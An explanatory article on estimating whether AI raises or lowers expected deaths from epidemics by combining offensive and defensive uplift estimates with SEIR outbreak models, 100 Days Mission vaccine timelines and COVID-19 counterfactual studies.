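# Estimating the net risk of AI in biology: weighing offensive and defensive uplift with outbreak models

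## What a net risk estimate is and what goes into it

A net risk estimate for AI in biology estimates how many more or fewer people would die in infectious disease outbreaks each year because AI systems exist. It counts both the help these systems give to people who want to cause an epidemic and the help they give to people trying to stop one. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which chat assistants are built on, along with specialised tools for designing and analysing biological molecules.

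AI could plausibly help both attackers and defenders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes models that monitor genomic data for signs of a new pathogen and guide the design of treatments.

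*Uplift* is the change in what people can achieve when they have an AI system, compared with the tools they had before. An assistant that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming or impressive its answers look. *Offensive uplift* is uplift for people trying to cause a harmful outbreak, and *defensive uplift* is uplift for people who detect outbreaks or who develop, make and deliver countermeasures such as vaccines. *Net risk* is the change in expected deaths per year after counting both.

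An estimate that counts only offensive uplift is gross, not net. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks, sets defensive uplift to zero and calls its total "gross" for that reason. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the harm in two of the model's attack categories, the total would drop from about $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Because this difference is so large, the paper describes a parallel model of defensive uplift as necessary work. Cyber risk is the easier case because the harm is measured in dollars and the defenders' share can be entered as a simple percentage that has no equivalent in biology.

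### Why the two kinds of uplift do not subtract

Evidence on the offensive side usually comes from uplift studies, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as controlled trials that compare a group with access to a model against a group without it. These studies measure the change in success rates. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, LLM access raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) from about 5% to over 17%.

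Even a figure like that depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. In the same study, the mean score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on one virology test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. Dividing the scores suggests that LLMs helped more with the virology test (a factor of 5.4 against 4.0), while subtracting them suggests that LLMs helped more with the human pathogens test (a gain of 0.31 against 0.23). The test results don't show which measure matters for the number of attacks.

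Answering biology questions correctly does not show that someone can do the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "real uplift risk" from knowledge-based uplift for this reason. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found that participants both with and without LLMs rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. It says benchmarks may overestimate how much LLMs help untrained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift estimates from such different kinds of study should not be compared directly. This warning applies even when both estimates are of offensive uplift, before defensive uplift is considered.

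Defensive results are reported in different units again. A developer may report a benchmark score, a better set of candidate molecules for a vaccine or drug, or the number of days cut from one step of a long process. None of these results shows that an epidemic was stopped. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using the company's models defensively, acknowledges this gap. It says that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical systems, and it calls for measurements that distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress.

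So an analyst who wants the difference between the two sides has to compare twelve percentage points of accuracy with, say, thirty days. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes the same problem in cybersecurity, where one model may be slightly better at finding vulnerabilities and a different model better at writing patches. The two abilities may not be measured on the same scale, and the outcome depends on how they interact. In biology they interact through an epidemic, and thirty days can save very few lives or a great many, depending on how fast the disease spreads.

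Offensive and defensive estimates can also be mismatched in date. At a 2025 roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had used models built in 2022. Comparing an offensive result from a 2022 model with a defensive forecast for a 2026 model will make the balance look favourable simply because the defensive model is newer. A net estimate therefore needs *paired estimates*, meaning an offensive and a defensive uplift estimate for the same AI system or capability level over the same period. The offensive estimate must also be tied to a particular type of actor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* stresses that lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states start from different baselines, and a small relative gain for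 a well-equipped group may matter more than a large one for a beginner.

### The common unit

Both kinds of uplift do eventually change the same thing, the number of people who die. The unit for a net estimate is expected deaths per year:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \text{outbreaks per year} \times \text{deaths per outbreak}$$

"Expected" means averaged over many possible years. An outbreak that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would kill one million people contributes 10,000 expected deaths per year, even though nobody dies of it in 99 years out of 100. Risk analysts already use this approach on the offensive side. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) multiplies the rate of attacks by the probability of success and the damage per successful attack, first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers with uplift. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI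 Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) gives the added risk from lone attackers in expected deaths per year (about 12,000 in one scenario).

The two kinds of uplift push mainly on different terms of the product.

| Term | Offensive uplift | Defensive uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks per year | Raises it: more people can attempt an attack, and more attempts succeed | Lowers it somewhat: earlier detection ends some outbreaks while they are still local |
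| Deaths per outbreak | May raise it, if attackers gain access to pathogens that spread faster or kill more | Lowers it: earlier warning, faster vaccines and treatments, better-aimed public health measures |

In an example with invented numbers, offensive uplift raises the yearly chance of the million-death outbreak from 1% to 1.5%, and defensive uplift cuts its death toll to 700,000. Expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 10,500 a year, a net increase of 500. The two effects would cancel if the toll fell by one third rather than 30%, which is the *break-even point*. If two teams estimated the effects separately, one would find 5,000 more deaths from offensive uplift and the other 3,000 fewer from defensive uplift, for a net increase of 2,000. That total is too high because it leaves out the lives that better defences save in the additional outbreaks. Both changes therefore have to go through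 one model together, even if the teams use the same unit.

The estimate also depends on which outbreaks the analyst counts. A faster vaccine works equally well against natural and deliberate epidemics, and OpenAI's plan defines biological threats to include natural outbreaks and accidental releases. Counting only attacks therefore leaves out part of what defenders gain, but including natural outbreaks may produce a favourable estimate even if attacks kill more people in total. Readers need to know which outbreaks the headline figure covers.

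### The epidemic quantities

The first term of the product, outbreaks per year, depends largely on people and their abilities. The second term requires a disease model, and a *race model* is suitable. In a race model, infections grow while detection and countermeasures are still being prepared. The model uses a few standard quantities, which can all be illustrated with one hypothetical virus.

The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes steps to slow the spread. If the virus has an R0 of 3, one case leads to 3 others, those 3 to 9, and those 9 to 27.

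*Generation time* is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. With a generation time of 5 days, the 27 infections occur about 15 days after the first.

*Doubling time* is how long the number of new infections takes to double. It follows, approximately, from the other two:

$$\text{doubling time} \approx \text{generation time} \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln R}$$

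Here R is the current reproduction number, which must be above 1. For the invented virus, the doubling time is about 3.2 days. A virus with the same R0 but a generation time of 10 days would have a doubling time of 6.3 days, so defenders can't tell much from R0 alone about how much time they have.

*Rt* is the reproduction number at time t, after people have changed their behaviour. Some authors also account for immunity when they calculate it, and others don't. Suppose people halve their contacts, so that each case of the invented virus would infect 1.5 others in a population without immunity, but a third of the population is immune. The epidemic has then stopped growing, and Rt is 1.0 if it accounts for immunity but 1.5 if it doesn't. The main modelling study of 100-day vaccines leaves immunity out. A figure for Rt can't be used unless its author says which definition applies.

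The *infection fatality ratio* (IFR) is the share of infected people who die. At an IFR of 0.5%, one million infections mean 5,000 deaths. The IFR is lower than the case fatality ratio, which divides deaths by diagnosed cases and so leaves out infections too mild to notice.

*Non-pharmaceutical interventions* (NPIs) are measures other than drugs and vaccines that reduce spread, such as school closures, stay-at-home orders, isolation and contact tracing. If closing schools brought the invented virus's Rt from 3 down to 2, with hardly anyone immune yet, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.2 to 5 days. Over thirty days, new infections would then multiply 64-fold instead of 729-fold. NPIs and fast vaccines affect each other's value. Strong measures reduce deaths during the wait for a vaccine, so a faster vaccine would prevent fewer of them, but they also keep more people uninfected whom the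 vaccine can protect when it arrives.

### The 100 Days Mission

Much of the research on faster response uses the target set by the *100 Days Mission*, which is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The idea began with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of public, private and charitable bodies that finances vaccine development. In March 2021, CEPI announced that it aimed to cut vaccine development to 100 days, about a third of the 314 days between the release of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence and the submission of Pfizer and BioNTech's trial data to regulators (CEPI, 2021). G7 leaders welcomed the mission at their Carbis Bay summit that June, and the G20 later endorsed it.

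The target has stayed at 100 days, but its starting point and scope have changed. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to Respond to Future Pandemic Threats*, the report to the G7 that gave the mission its name, widened the goal to include diagnostic tests and treatments, and started the count when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency. By December 2021, the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* referred instead to a threat "being detected". The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Second 100 Day Mission Implementation Report* returned to the WHO declaration but called for products to be deployed, as well as developed, within the 100 days. The definition above follows CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, which has the current wording for vaccines.

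The choice of start date matters. The SARS-CoV-2 genome was published on 10 January 2020 and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, so a 100-day vaccine would have been due on 19 April counting from the genome, or on 9 May counting from the declaration. If the invented virus spread unchecked, those twenty days would be four generations, and there would be 81 times as many new infections.

No version of the clock starts at the first infection, and most stop before anyone has received a dose. A race model needs the *time to protection*, which is the number of days from the first infection until enough people are protected to change the epidemic's course. This includes the weeks when the disease spreads unnoticed, and the time needed to make the doses, deliver them and let immunity develop. An AI tool that shortens vaccine design by a month may shorten the time to protection by a month,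 or not at all if the finished design would have to wait for a factory anyway.

### Who would use a net estimate

AI developers decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Their safety frameworks often base these decisions on uplift without stating how much is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes one framework for setting a threshold of "material uplift" without a number. Developers could set a numerical threshold using expected deaths, and Righetti wants such figures to help decision-makers weigh the cost of further safeguards before release. But a developer would need a separate estimate for each way of releasing the model. Under OpenAI's plan, vetted institutions get stronger capabilities than the public, which could preserve much of the defensive uplift while removing much of the offensive uplift, if the vetting and safeguards hold.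 OpenAI also writes in the plan that evaluation must cover "both sides of the ledger", and that societies need these capabilities to strengthen resilience faster than they increase risk. The second statement is a claim about net risk, but OpenAI, which has products to offer for defensive use, gives no figure for how fast either would increase.

Governments have to consider all models and all attackers at once, and they have more policy options. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls on the United States to invest in surveillance, countermeasures, forensics, model safeguards and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A ministry with a limited budget would ask which of these lowers expected deaths most and how sure anyone is of the sign. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench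 measures that do not work and waiting may leave society exposed. An estimate that identified the two or three inputs on which the sign depends would help here even if its central figure were poor, because governments could use it to decide what to measure next.

Funders of countermeasures, such as CEPI, care less about the total risk than about how many deaths a response one day faster would prevent, and which step can be shortened by a day for the least money. They also have to consider the offensive side. If attacks become more frequent, each day cut from the response would prevent more deaths per year on average, so a rise in net risk can strengthen the case for their spending.

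### The order of the work

The outbreak model comes first because the analyst needs it to convert days saved into deaths averted. The published studies of 100-day vaccines then show how much speed was worth in a real pandemic and how far that value depends on the disease and on the NPIs in force. Next, the analyst converts defensive uplift into days saved, counting only the steps that delay protection. Offensive uplift changes the number of outbreaks per year and, where attackers gain access to worse pathogens, the deaths each one causes. The analyst runs the combined model on paired estimates of offensive and defensive uplift, then varies the assumptions one at a time, and then several at once, to find the ones that flip the result from fewer deaths to more.

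## Model the race between spread and response

While almost everyone can still catch a disease, an epidemic grows by roughly the same percentage every day. If there is one case on day 0, the number of people infected at time t is about

$$I(t) = e^{rt}$$

where r is the growth rate per day. To get r from the reproduction number, an analyst needs a model of how long people stay infectious. The simplest is the SIR model, in which people move from susceptible (S) to infectious (I) to recovered or dead (R), with the same chance of leaving the infectious group on every day of the illness. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, shows how the growth rate and the reproduction number determine each other in this model. If T is the mean generation time and R is the current reproduction number, leaving immunity out, then

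$$r = \frac{R-1}{T}$$

An invented virus with a generation time of 6 days starts from one case in a population of 10 million. At R = 2.5, the growth rate r is 0.25 per day, so infections double every 2.8 days and at that pace would reach the whole population in about 64 days. A vaccine that protected everyone on either day 100 or day 300 would be too late. At R = 1.2, r is only 0.033 per day, which gives about 28 current infections on day 100 and about 22,000 (0.2% of the population) on day 300, so either vaccine would arrive in time to prevent most of the epidemic.

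The formula for r depends on how much generation times vary from one infection to the next. In the SIR model they vary a lot, and the quickest transmissions speed up the early growth. The doubling-time formula given earlier, with ln R in place of R − 1, assumes no variation at all; *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses it for two mosquito-borne viruses. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a general formula for generation times that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or skewed curve. Written in terms of the mean T and a shape number a, it is

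$$r = \frac{a}{T}\left(R^{1/a}-1\right)$$

With a = 1 this is the SIR formula, and as a grows it approaches ln R / T. For the invented virus at R = 2.5, the choice of a makes a large difference.

| Variation in generation time | Growth rate per day | Doubling time | Days for extrapolated growth to reach 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR model (a = 1) | 0.25 | 2.8 days | 64 |
| Latent and infectious periods averaging 3 days each (a = 2) | 0.19 | 3.6 days | 83 |
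| None | 0.15 | 4.5 days | 106 |

In the last row, the epidemic is still near its peak on day 100, so a vaccine on that day could prevent much of it. Two teams could therefore agree on R and the mean generation time but disagree about whether a 100-day vaccine would help. Where there are data, it is safer to start from the observed doubling time and work back to R. A doubling time of 3.6 days implies an R of about 2.2, 2.5 or 3.2 under the three assumptions, but the early epidemic grows at the right speed under all of them. But the growth rate is itself hard to measure. When Ma fitted growth rates to a simulated epidemic, the estimate fell as the fitting window lengthened, and he knows of no reliable way to choose the window.

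### The full model

Exponential growth has no ceiling. On day 70 the formula gives the invented virus 40 million current infections in a population of 10 million. A usable model has to keep track of how many people are left to infect, and for most diseases it also needs a latent stage, between catching the infection and being able to pass it on. The SEIR model has both (E stands for "exposed", meaning infected but not yet infectious). With a term p(t) for vaccination, its equations are

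$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta(t)\frac{SI}{N} - p(t)$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta(t)\frac{SI}{N} - \sigma E$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I + p(t)$$

N is the population. The mean latent period is 1/σ, the mean infectious period is 1/γ, and the two add up to the mean generation time. The transmission rate β(t) falls when people reduce their contacts, so this is where NPIs enter. The ratio β(t)/γ is Rt without immunity, and multiplying it by S/N gives Rt with immunity. (The R in the last equation is the recovered or protected group, an unfortunate clash of letters that is standard in the field.)

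The vaccination term p(t) is the number of susceptible people who gain protection each day. It stays at zero until the first recipients become immune, then equals the number of doses clinics gave a week or two earlier, times the vaccine's efficacy against infection, times the share of recipients who had not already caught the disease. Deaths equal the IFR times the number of people who have left S through infection.

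That last step works only for a vaccine that blocks infection. Many vaccines prevent severe disease much better than they prevent infection. In *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine*, Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues (2025) model a future pandemic of a SARS-like virus and assume that the vaccine made for it is 95% effective against severe disease but 55% effective against infection. A model for such a vaccine needs a separate group of vaccinated people who can still catch the virus but have a lower IFR.

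If nobody intervenes, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies the final-size equation:

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the equation z = 1 − e^(−R0·z) by counting transmissions. If a fraction z of N people catch the disease and each passes it on R0 times, including to people who have already had it, there are R0·z·N transmissions. Spread at random over N people, that is an average of R0·z each, so the chance of receiving none is e^(−R0·z), which equals the uninfected fraction, 1 − z. For R0 = 2.5, starting with z = 1 on the right-hand side and repeatedly substituting the result gives 0.918, 0.899, 0.894, and settles at 0.893, or 8.9 million people out of 10 million. For R0 = 1.2, z is 31%.

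The final size is a useful check on the code, because a simulation without vaccines or NPIs should reach it. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that the derivation requires each person's susceptibility to stay constant, so the result does not apply if people change their behaviour partway through, such as by cutting their contacts when infections are high. If a simulated epidemic with school closures in the middle still ends at 89%, the code probably never applied the closures to the transmission term.

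An epidemic stops growing well before it reaches its final size. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* gives the herd immunity threshold, the immune share above which infections decline, as 1 − 1/R0. That is 60% at R0 = 2.5 and 33% at 1.5. A vaccine that stops only 55% of infections can't reach the 60% threshold even if everyone takes it, unless vaccinated people who catch the virus are also less likely to pass it on. For such a vaccine, the time to protection strictly has no end point, so the analyst has to estimate when enough of the people likely to die will have had a dose.

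### The parts of the time to protection

The time to protection is a sum of five delays:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{detect}} + \tau_{\text{develop}} + \tau_{\text{manufacture}} + \tau_{\text{deliver}} + \tau_{\text{immunity}}$$

Steps can overlap, for instance when a manufacturer starts production before regulators approve the vaccine, and τ is then shorter than the sum.

The 100 Days Mission counts only from recognition, and covers the second delay and the preparation for the third. How long detection takes depends on the epidemic. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Whittaker and colleagues start the response on the first day with at least five hospital admissions. If 5% of infections lead to an admission, as they assume for a virus like SARS-CoV-2, that threshold corresponds to about 100 new infections a day. The invented virus reaches that level on day 22 at R = 2.5, day 72 at R = 1.5 and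 day 186 at R = 1.2, even ignoring the days between infection and admission. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would be ready for manufacture on day 122, 172 or 286, respectively.

Slow epidemics therefore stay hidden longer. The delay does less damage than one might expect from its length, because all three epidemics have the same number of new infections per day when they are detected.

Once a vaccine has been developed, manufacturing lead times are weeks or months, depending on whether a factory is ready. Delivery takes longer still. Whittaker and colleagues assume that a country vaccinates 3.5% of its population per week, a rate they take from upper-middle-income countries during COVID-19. At that rate, vaccinating everyone over 60 takes about four weeks if they make up 15% of the population, and vaccinating 60% of all residents takes about 17 weeks. Immunity then takes time to develop.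 In the first trials of the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine, most adults responded 8 to 14 days after a dose, according to *Modeling vaccination campaigns and the Fall/Winter 2009 activity of the new A(H1N1)* (2010).

A "100-day vaccine" would not affect the epidemic until day 244 if detection took 40 days, development 100, manufacture 30, delivery 60 and immunity 14. These figures are invented but plausible.

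### What a saved day is worth

Suppose, generously, that everyone gains full protection at once on day τ and transmission stops. Total deaths are then the IFR times all infections up to day τ:

$$D(\tau) = \text{IFR} \times C(\tau)$$

Here C(τ) is the cumulative number of infections. Shortening τ by one day saves a number of lives equal to the IFR times the number of people who would have been infected that day, which is the slope of D(τ) at that point. D(τ) is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, steep around the peak of the outbreak, and flat again once few people are left to infect.

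In the SIR version of the model, with R = 2.5 and an IFR of 0.5%, the number of deaths prevented by having protection ten days earlier varies more than a hundredfold with timing. Moving protection from day 100 to day 90 prevents about 400 deaths, and moving it from day 70 to day 60 prevents about 20,000. Moving it from day 40 to day 30 prevents only about 170, because the epidemic has barely begun by then.

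The curve also shows why a much faster response can make little difference. The next table compares the outcomes when protection arrives 100 days and 300 days after the first infection.

| R during the wait | Day of peak | Infections with no vaccine | Infections if protection comes on day 100 | Infections if protection comes on day 300 | Deaths prevented by the 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
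| 2.5 | 66 | 8.93 million | 8.89 million | 8.93 million | about 170 |
| 1.5 | 179 | 5.83 million | 12,500 | 5.83 million | about 29,000 |
| 1.2 | 401 | 3.14 million | 160 | 126,000 | about 630 |

At R = 2.5 both dates fall after the epidemic, and at R = 1.2 both fall long before its peak. The peak lies between them only at R = 1.5. If the count starts at recognition, protection at R = 1.5 comes on day 172 at the earliest, after about 2.5 million people have caught the virus, and the 200 days save about 16,500 lives instead of 29,000. An analyst who treats "100 days" as the time to protection would overstate the benefit by three quarters in this case, even without counting time for manufacture or delivery.

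Published models of real diseases produce the same curve, though each shows only part of it. The two influenza models below compare start times on either side of the steep part. For a pandemic in the United States, *Economic Impacts of Initiating Vaccination at 3 Months vs. 6 Months* reports that starting vaccination three months after the declaration would prevent up to 95% of deaths, while starting at six months would prevent at most 21%. In a model of Vancouver in 2009, with R0 = 1.4, vaccination cut deaths by 80–87% if the campaign began two weeks before the epidemic and by 16–20% with the actual start in late October (*Vaccination against 2009 pandemic H1N1 in a population dynamical model of Vancouver*).

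Norway's 2009 epidemic gives an idea of the curve's slope at different points. *Effect of Vaccines and Antivirals during the Major 2009 A(H1N1) Pandemic Wave* found that Norway's vaccination campaign would have had to start 6 weeks earlier to halve the share of people who fell ill, and 12.5 weeks earlier to cut it by 75%. The second six weeks or so would therefore have achieved half the reduction of the first. For yellow fever in Angola in 2015–16, *Mathematical modelling to inform outbreak response vaccination* (2024), a review, cites a study in which a 60-day delay more than doubled deaths and a 180-day delay raised them five-fold. Deaths rose fairly steadily with each day of delay, which suggests that the actual response came while the curve was still climbing.

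Once a vaccine is already very late, further delay makes little difference. Bui, Eksioglu and Proano (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Vaccine Hesitancy on the Allocation of Vital Resources*, simulated five months of an epidemic and found no statistically significant difference between a rollout in the last month and no vaccine at all, although having no vaccine led to 4.88 times as many deaths as having one from the start. The simulation slightly understates the benefit of a late rollout, because some of it would come after the five months. *Strategies for Early Vaccination During Novel Influenza Outbreaks* concludes that when the reproduction number is high enough, starting vaccination after the epidemic has begun has little or no effect on how many people fall ill.

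*Guiding Investments in Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, by the consultancy Pharos Global Health and partly funded by CEPI, finds that speed to first protection and the rate of rollout matter most in faster-moving epidemics. This can be true up to a point. Infections rise more steeply in a faster epidemic, so each day saved matters more if the response arrives during the rise, but the rise is also shorter and comes sooner. Past some value of R, even the fastest feasible response arrives after the rise is over.

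Real campaigns also take months, so people gain protection at different points along the curve. This smooths the S but doesn't remove it. Whittaker and colleagues study a stockpiled vaccine against the whole family of SARS-like viruses. With moderate NPIs, they find that it prevents 3.8 deaths per 1,000 people if the campaign finishes within two months and 2.7 if it takes five.

### How NPIs move an outbreak along the curve

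The three rows of the table could describe a single virus with an R0 of 2.5. The first row applies if nobody reacts. If people cut transmission by 40%, R falls to 1.5, and if they cut it by 52%, R falls to 1.2. Beyond 60%, the outbreak shrinks. As NPIs become stricter, the value of the 200 days therefore rises from 170 lives to 29,000 and then falls to 630, even though the virus and the vaccine stay the same.

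Whittaker and colleagues' results fit the top row. With an R0 of 2.5, no NPIs and only the virus-specific vaccine, they project 8.6 deaths per 1,000 people when that vaccine takes 250 days from detection, and similar results when it takes 100. For the same R0 and the study's IFR of 1%, the final-size equation gives 8.9 deaths per 1,000 with no vaccine, so the vaccine saves hardly anyone at either date. At R0 = 1.5, they find that even the 250-day vaccine arrives before the virus has spread widely, whereas the simple model here would put the peak before that vaccine arrives. A model this small gives only rough dates, so it is not a reliable way to find the day when the curve turns steep.

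The last row of the table assumes that people keep up the 52% cut for 300 days. If they stop on day 150, R returns to 2.5 with about 150 current infections and almost everyone still susceptible. The epidemic then peaks within about seven weeks and ends long before day 300, with about 44,600 deaths. Having protection on day 100 instead of day 300 would therefore save more than 44,000 lives, compared with 630 when the measures held. How long a population will tolerate restrictions may be the hardest input to estimate, and here it matters more than anything about the vaccine. Measures that held for part of the time also explain why CEPI can cite 8.3 million averted deaths for a 100-day COVID-19 vaccine, even though an unchecked virus with R0 = 2.5 would have spread through the population before that vaccine arrived.

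Models of real epidemics show that NPIs can delay the peak by weeks. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months* removed NPIs from a model of four regions but kept the vaccines. Weekly deaths then peaked three weeks earlier in London and Lombardy and five weeks earlier in São Paulo, and the peaks across the four regions were 4.7 to 8.8 times as high. For the 2009 influenza pandemic, *Modeling vaccination campaigns and the Fall/Winter 2009 activity of the new A(H1N1)* found that mass vaccination from mid-October might not reduce total cases much unless other measures first delayed the peak. Starting vaccination a week sooner in that model reduced the wave by about a further 10%, while varying vaccine efficacy from 50% to 90% changed the height of the peak by at most 5%.

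When NPIs are strict, part of the benefit of a fast vaccine is fewer days of restrictions rather than fewer deaths. Whittaker and colleagues estimated how much the stockpiled vaccine could shorten NPIs while keeping deaths at the same level. In a scenario with a short strict period followed by mild measures, it shortened them by 85 days (from 136 to 51) if the virus-specific vaccine took 250 days, but by only 4 days if it took 100. A net risk estimate in expected deaths leaves this benefit out, so it will undervalue speed wherever governments would use a vaccine mainly to reopen sooner.

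### Early containment and the role of chance

Early in an outbreak, health workers may be able to stop it without a new vaccine. If isolation and contact tracing bring R down to 0.8, each current infection leads to four more on average before transmission dies out (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on). With 28 current infections, about 110 more people are infected, and the outbreak is over before a vaccine arrives 200 days later. With 22,000, the total is 88,000 more, and it is doubtful that tracing can still work at that scale. Detecting the outbreak even days earlier is therefore very valuable. At the growth rate for R = 2.5, an outbreak found a week earlier is about a sixth of the size.

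Vaccines are rarely fast enough to contain an outbreak. Whittaker and colleagues simulated ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each case, with a stockpiled vaccine available from the start. They counted an outbreak as contained if it stayed below 10,000 infections. For a virus like the one that caused SARS in 2003, with a generation time of 12 days and no spread before symptoms, ring vaccination contained every outbreak with an R0 of up to 1.5 if immunity developed within a week, but fewer than 1% if it took two weeks. For a virus like SARS-CoV-2, containing outbreaks with an R0 of up to 1.5 required immunity within two days. Adding quarantine raised the R0 limit to 2, but immunity still had to develop within two days. The vaccine has to protect contacts before they infect others, so immunity has to develop quickly relative to the generation time. Whittaker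 and colleagues suggest using antibodies, which protect sooner.

These simulations are stochastic, meaning that each infected person infects a random number of others. Small outbreaks need to be modeled this way because they can die out by chance. The deterministic equations above give the average, which for R = 1.2 is 28 current infections on day 100, but hardly any real outbreak would look like that. In the stochastic SIR model, an outbreak from a single case dies out by chance with probability 1/R, which is 83% at R = 1.2 and 40% at R = 2.5. At R = 1.2, about 17 in 100 outbreaks are still going on day 100, with roughly 160 current infections each. If a few people cause most of the transmission, even more outbreaks die out.

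With n independent introductions the chance that all of them die out falls to (1/R)^n. *A Comparative Analysis of Influenza Vaccination Programs* found in a network model that additional separate introductions raise the probability of an epidemic faster than additional people in the same initial cluster. Expected deaths are then approximately

$$\text{expected deaths} \approx \left(1 - R^{-n}\right) \times \text{deaths in an epidemic that takes off}$$

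A deterministic model leaves out the chance that an outbreak dies out early, so it overstates the expected toll of one introduction at R = 1.2 six-fold. Chance matters much less once there are a few dozen current infections, and the analyst can then switch to the deterministic SEIR equations. At R = 1.2, for example, the chains of transmission from 28 infections all die out less than 1% of the time.

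A deterministic model is being used beyond its range if every introduction in its output becomes an epidemic, or if the number of infected people falls below one during strict measures and then grows back after they end. An epidemic can't restart from a fraction of an infected person, so this regrowth makes containment look pointless and vaccines look more necessary than they are.

### Age groups and countries

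The model so far treats everyone as interchangeable. This is good enough for a first comparison of response times, but it gives wrong results when the people who spread the disease differ from the people who die of it. Under the vaccination rate quoted above, everyone over 60 is vaccinated after four weeks, when 85% of the population is still unvaccinated and transmission is almost unchanged. If older people account for most of the deaths, the campaign has by then protected most of the people who would otherwise die. A model with one age group and one average IFR would show the vaccine preventing very few deaths by that date. The error appears in the output as deaths and infections falling by the same percentage during a campaign that started with the elderly.

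Age groups also affect the speed of the epidemic. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the relationship between Rt and the growth rate depends on who contacts whom, so an analyst who adds age groups to a model has to recheck the doubling time.

Modelling countries separately matters when the virus or the vaccine reaches them at different times. A model that treats the world as one well-mixed population has a single peak, so it misses the lives that a faster vaccine saves in countries the virus reaches late. Those countries may have months of warning, and a vaccine that is too late for the country of origin can still be in time for them. In their preprint, Whittaker and colleagues compared countries where the virus arrived before it was detected abroad with countries where it arrived afterwards. With a vaccine ready in 100 days, the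 late-arrival countries had little community transmission before doses arrived, but the early-arrival countries had a great deal when R0 was 2.5 or more.

A model can also err the other way by assuming that doses arrive everywhere on the same day. During COVID-19, the median European country reached 1% vaccination coverage 32 days after the first country did, and the median African country 135 days after. Whittaker and colleagues added these delays to a 250-day development time at R0 = 1.5 and estimated that the stockpiled vaccine would prevent 0.18 deaths per 1,000 people during the wait for the new vaccine with the European delay, and 1.75 with the African one. The roughly 100-day difference in delivery raised the number of preventable deaths about tenfold, and designing the vaccine faster would not have removed that difference.

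## Estimate how many deaths faster vaccines prevent

COVID-19 offers the best evidence of how many deaths a faster vaccine could prevent, because researchers know roughly how many people died, when they died and what restrictions were in force. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the release of the virus's genome. They estimated that 8.33 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021, which is 57% of all excess deaths (deaths beyond the usual number for the time of year). This estimate assumes that every country would have kept the same restrictions it had in reality. If countries had lifted restrictions sooner because they had a vaccine, the estimate would fall to 7.12 or 5.76 million, depending on how quickly they reopened.

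### How the rerun works

The model is an SEIR with extra stages for hospital care, booster doses and fading immunity. Barnsley and colleagues fitted it separately to 180 countries and territories. They left out China because the known epidemic began there and because its population is large enough to strongly affect the total.

The fitting procedure looks for the Rt curve that best reproduces each country's excess deaths. Official death counts would have been a worse target because many countries missed a large share of COVID-19 deaths. The choice makes a big difference. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the model to estimate how many deaths the real vaccination campaign prevented in its first year. Fitting the model to official deaths gave 14.4 million, while fitting it to excess deaths gave almost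 20 million.

The Rt curve excludes immunity because the rerun changes how many people have it. With an earlier vaccine, fewer people catch the virus in 2020, so fewer have immunity from infection in 2021. A curve that included immunity from the real pandemic would count some people as immune who were never infected in the rerun. The model therefore recalculates immunity as the rerun proceeds. The curve itself stays the same, including the effect of restrictions and the arrival of the more transmissible delta variant in 2021.

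The rerun then moves each country's vaccination campaign forward by 232 days without changing its pace. A country that started on 1 March 2021 starts on 12 July 2020 instead. Rich countries still get doses before poor ones.

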